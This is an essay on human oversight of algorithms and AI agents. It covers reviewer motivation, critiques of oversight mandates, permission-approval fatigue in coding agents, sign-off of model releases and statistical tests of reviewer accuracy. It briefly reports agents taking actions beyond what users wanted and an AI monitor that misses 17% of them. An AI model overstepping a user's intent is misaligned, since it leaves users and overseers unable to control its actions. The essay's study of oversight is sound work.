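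Reviewers also need to feel that their work matters. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and were unsure whether their comments made any difference. Their doubts were reasonable, because the lecturer used the comments to update the assistant only once. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the task more stimulating, but no interface change removed their uncertainty.

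Drawing on earlier research, Faas and colleagues say overseers need knowledge of the system, the power to affect it, the ability to stay attentive and the motivation to do the job. The AI Act and the British test cover knowledge and power fairly well but barely mention motivation, although the evidence on caseworkers suggests that people with identical training and authority may still differ in motivation.

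The AI Act's requirement that reviewers be able to stay aware of automation bias has some basis in research, but awareness may do little. In a European Commission experiment on hiring and lending, telling professionals that a system could lead them to discriminate made no detectable difference to how much weight they gave its advice. Article 14 of the Act also mentions only the risk of relying too much on a system, although reviewers can also err by rejecting good advice. Bail judges made their decisions less accurate on average by overriding an algorithm, so a warning that made such reviewers more sceptical could make their decisions worse.

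### Can a duty to review make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some banned decisions made solely by algorithms, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and others required officials' involvement to be meaningful. All of them relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the research Green reviewed suggested that people mostly cannot do so reliably.

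Green's more troubling claim is that a duty to review can therefore make it easier for an agency to adopt an unreliable or unfair system. The agency can point to the human reviewer as a safeguard, and lawmakers may then accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the official who approved the decision, which can make it harder to hold anyone powerful responsible.

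Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses benefits to 10% of eligible applicants. A legislature might reject the algorithm at that error rate but accept it if it expects reviewers to correct 80% of the errors, leaving 2%. If reviewers actually correct only 20%, the rate is 8%. The reviewers still reduce errors, but the legislature adopted the system only because it expected them to correct more. Whether people are better off depends on how many eligible applicants the old system refused.

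Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence and decide whether to allow the system.

One reply is that people often need a reviewer for reasons other than accuracy. A parent who has lost a benefit may have evidence that no database contains, and only a person with authority to reopen the case can take it into account. Green's criticism applies less to this kind of review, because the affected person requests it and it adds new information. Reviewers can still fail, as they did in the Dutch childcare benefit affair, when officials ignored evidence that parents sent in.

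There is also evidence that some reviewers catch errors. Child welfare screeners in the United States were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, probably because they knew things that the model did not. Green's general conclusion therefore seems too strong if it means that human review never works. It holds up better as a claim that agencies bear the burden of proof, since results vary too much between settings for them to assume their own reviewers will do well.

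Johann Laux accepted much of the criticism but reached a different conclusion in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Laux argued that lawmakers should design oversight assuming that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, much as democratic constitutions do with people in power. For example, overseers would hold their roles for limited periods, make some decisions jointly, give reasons and answer to someone else.

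This makes Laux's position compatible with Green's, because both would stop treating the reviewer as a safeguard that needs no checking. A weakness of Green's proposal is that an agency would test its reviewers before launch, when they are few, well trained and aware that others are watching. A pilot in which they catch 80% of errors could be used to justify a system in which tired reviewers catch 40% two years later. The agency would also have to measure reviewers' performance regularly after launch.

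### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents carry out tasks such as editing files, running commands or sending messages, and many ask the user's permission before they act. Signing off takes seconds, and a user may do it dozens of times a day. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. It warned that people who approve so many requests stop paying close attention.

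The approval rate alone does not show whether users have stopped paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which would do harm. A careful user refuses all 10, along with 60 harmless requests that they do not need. An inattentive user refuses 70 at random and on average stops fewer than one of the harmful actions (10 × 0.07 = 0.7). Both users approve 93% of requests, so a reviewer can tell them apart only by knowing which requests they should have refused.

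Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interpreted this as people switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and the new approach need not be less safe. But the figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and the experienced users may be those who trusted the agent from the start and kept using it. They may also have interrupted more because they gave the agent harder tasks. The figures do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

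Faas and colleagues distinguish between people who must approve every action, and so are part of the process, and people who stand outside it and can step in. Those who approve actions as a matter of routine provide no oversight, while those outside the process may provide more if they are attentive. On this view, removing most requests for approval could improve oversight. Reading 200 requests a day for ten seconds each takes 33 minutes. If only five of the requested actions could do serious damage, the user could spend two minutes on each of those and still save over 20 minutes.

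The ICO appears to favour something similar. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that in October the ICO called for approval thresholds in proportion to what an agent could do with personal data, and cited human approval of high-risk actions as an emerging practice. But somebody has to decide in advance which actions are high-risk, which is difficult because deleting a folder may be trivial in one project and disastrous in another.

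Anthropic's solution was to have a second AI model judge whether to block an action. In its tests, this model missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from under 10% to about 30%. Still, the same kind of figure is needed for human approvers, because it measures how many mistakes got through rather than how many requests were approved.

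### Who signs off a model's release

Decisions to release a new AI model are far rarer and affect far more people. Leading developers have published frameworks that set out who makes these decisions. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive appoints, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

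Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and had to inform the board before going ahead. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, the company may release a model that reaches specified levels of dangerous capability only after an internal governance body has judged the written case for its safety adequate.

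These frameworks specify which documents the approvers must see and, to varying degrees, who the approvers are. None of the three describes how to test whether the approvers can tell a sound safety case from a flawed one. The approvers also lead or work for the company that wants to release the model. Prendergast's argument that an organisation may want biased officials is troubling when applied here, because an approver who is keen to release the model will look harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it is not.

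In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so the developer formally keeps the final decision. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concluded that the government was in practice licensing models. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders have little way to judge how its reviewers decide.

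### How far the evidence on caseworkers applies

No published study appears to have linked the attitudes of people who approve AI agents' actions or model releases to what happened afterwards. Any claim that these attitudes matter is therefore inferred from studies of caseworkers, judges and participants in experiments.

The main reason to accept the inference is that approvers and benefits officials make similar decisions. Like an official with a doubtful claim, an approver has to decide on incomplete evidence, so two approvers who disagree about how bad a delay is compared with a harmful release will decide borderline cases differently. Supervisors can easily see that someone approved a release, but not how carefully they reviewed it. In Sweden, caseworkers left out about a third of the legally required eligibility checks, and their attitudes toward the rules were associated with how soon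 they did the first one.

The comparison between caseworkers and users of AI agents is imperfect, because a caseworker can let a deadline pass without doing the check, whereas software can prevent an agent from acting until someone clicks "approve". The user may still review the action badly but cannot skip the step. However, many users can turn off approval requests altogether, which gives them more discretion than any caseworker has over a statutory check. Users also have a stronger personal reason to be careful, because they risk their own files and reputation, while a caseworker's mistakes mostly harm someone else.

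Release decisions differ even more from casework. Several people usually contribute, they have weeks rather than minutes, and they share an employer with a strong interest in the outcome. Differences between individuals may therefore matter less than a view shared across the company. The change in Swedish sickness insurance after 2015 suggests that a shared view can alter decisions throughout an organisation, but comparing individual approvers would not reveal this effect.

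The size of the effect is even harder to apply to AI sign-off. Ordinary differences in Swedish caseworkers' attitudes toward the rules were associated with a change of about one percentage point in returns to work. An equally small difference between two approvers would hardly matter for a single routine action by an agent, but it could matter a great deal for a release that affects hundreds of millions of people. Nobody has the data to estimate how large the difference between approvers would be.

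### Finding out how well reviewers decide

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers' decisions differ without knowing their attitudes. The simplest measure is to record whether they carried out the required steps. The log should show when the reviewer opened the case, whether they looked at the underlying evidence and what they decided, including when they agreed with the system. Such a log would have revealed that the recruiting manager only glanced at applicants marked red. But it cannot show whether a reviewer who opened the file thought about it, and staff who know that it records time may leave files open for longer.

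Assigning cases at random makes reviewers comparable. Suppose two reviewers each receive 300 randomly chosen cases, and one overrides the system in 6% of them and the other in 14%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.4 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 8-point gap. The organisation then knows that some outcomes depend on who reviews the case, though it does not yet know which reviewer is right.

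An organisation needs cases with known answers to check whether reviewers notice faults. It can insert cases with deliberate faults into the normal flow of work, without telling reviewers which they are, and remove them before any decision takes effect. Airports test screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

The number of test cases depends on how small a difference the organisation wants to detect. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of faults and another 70%. Let p₁ and p₂ be these rates and p̄ their average, 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each reviewer needs about

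n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

test cases. With these rates, the top line is (1.96 × 0.566 + 0.84 × 0.548)², or about 2.46. Dividing by 0.2² gives 62 faulty cases for each reviewer. Smaller differences require many more.

| Better reviewer catches | Other reviewer catches | Faulty test cases needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 62 |
| 90% | 80% | 199 |
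| 90% | 85% | 686 |

If one case in 50 is a test, a reviewer has to handle 3,100 cases to see 62 tests, which takes 155 working days at 20 cases a day. Waiting for 62 real faults would usually take longer. If 1% of ordinary cases contain a fault, the reviewer would have to handle 6,200 ordinary cases, and somebody would have to find every fault the reviewer missed.

An organisation that compares every reviewer with every other should also expect false alarms. Ten reviewers make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level (45 × 0.05). Using the first round of tests to decide whom to test again is safer than using it to remove someone's authority.

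The tests should include sound cases as well, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault. Suppose Reviewer A catches 90% of faults but also rejects 30% of sound cases, while Reviewer B catches 70% and rejects 10%. Psychologists measure the ability to tell two kinds of case apart with

d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of sound cases rejected)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. For A this is 1.28 − (−0.52), and for B it is 0.52 − (−1.28). Both come to 1.80, so the two are equally skilled. A is simply quicker to reject.

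More training would do little to make A's and B's decisions more alike, because neither is better at recognising faults. They need to agree on how many sound cases are worth stopping to catch one fault. Among 1,000 cases with 50 faults, A catches 45 and wrongly stops 285, while B catches 35 and wrongly stops 95. A therefore catches ten more faults but wrongly stops 190 more cases, which may be reasonable for dangerous commands but not for job applications. If A's *d′* were higher than B's, a manager would have a reason to find out what A notices that B does not.

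Faults that managers invent for test cases may be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers who expect tests may be more alert than usual. The extra alertness is welcome if the tests continue indefinitely, but results from a single round may overstate how well reviewers normally perform.

A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses. From December 2027, the AI Act will require a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification systems, such as live facial recognition. At least two competent people will have to verify a match separately before an organisation acts on it. National or EU lawmakers may waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply where a false match could do the most harm.

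A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If each misses 30% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 9% of faults (0.3 × 0.3). But suppose 20 of every 100 faults are of a kind neither can recognise, perhaps because both had the same training. Each then misses 10 of the other 80, and both miss the same one only about once, so together they miss about 21 faults in 100. A second reviewer with different expertise can therefore help more than one with the same background, and the second reviewer should decide before seeing the first one's answer.

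Release decisions are too rare for most of these measures. A developer that releases six models a year would make only 60 decisions in ten years, and few would involve a known fault. It could instead give its approvers safety reports on earlier models, some with errors inserted, and have each approver record a verdict alone before they meet. If approvers did the same for real releases, the records would at least show how often they disagreed and whose view prevailed.
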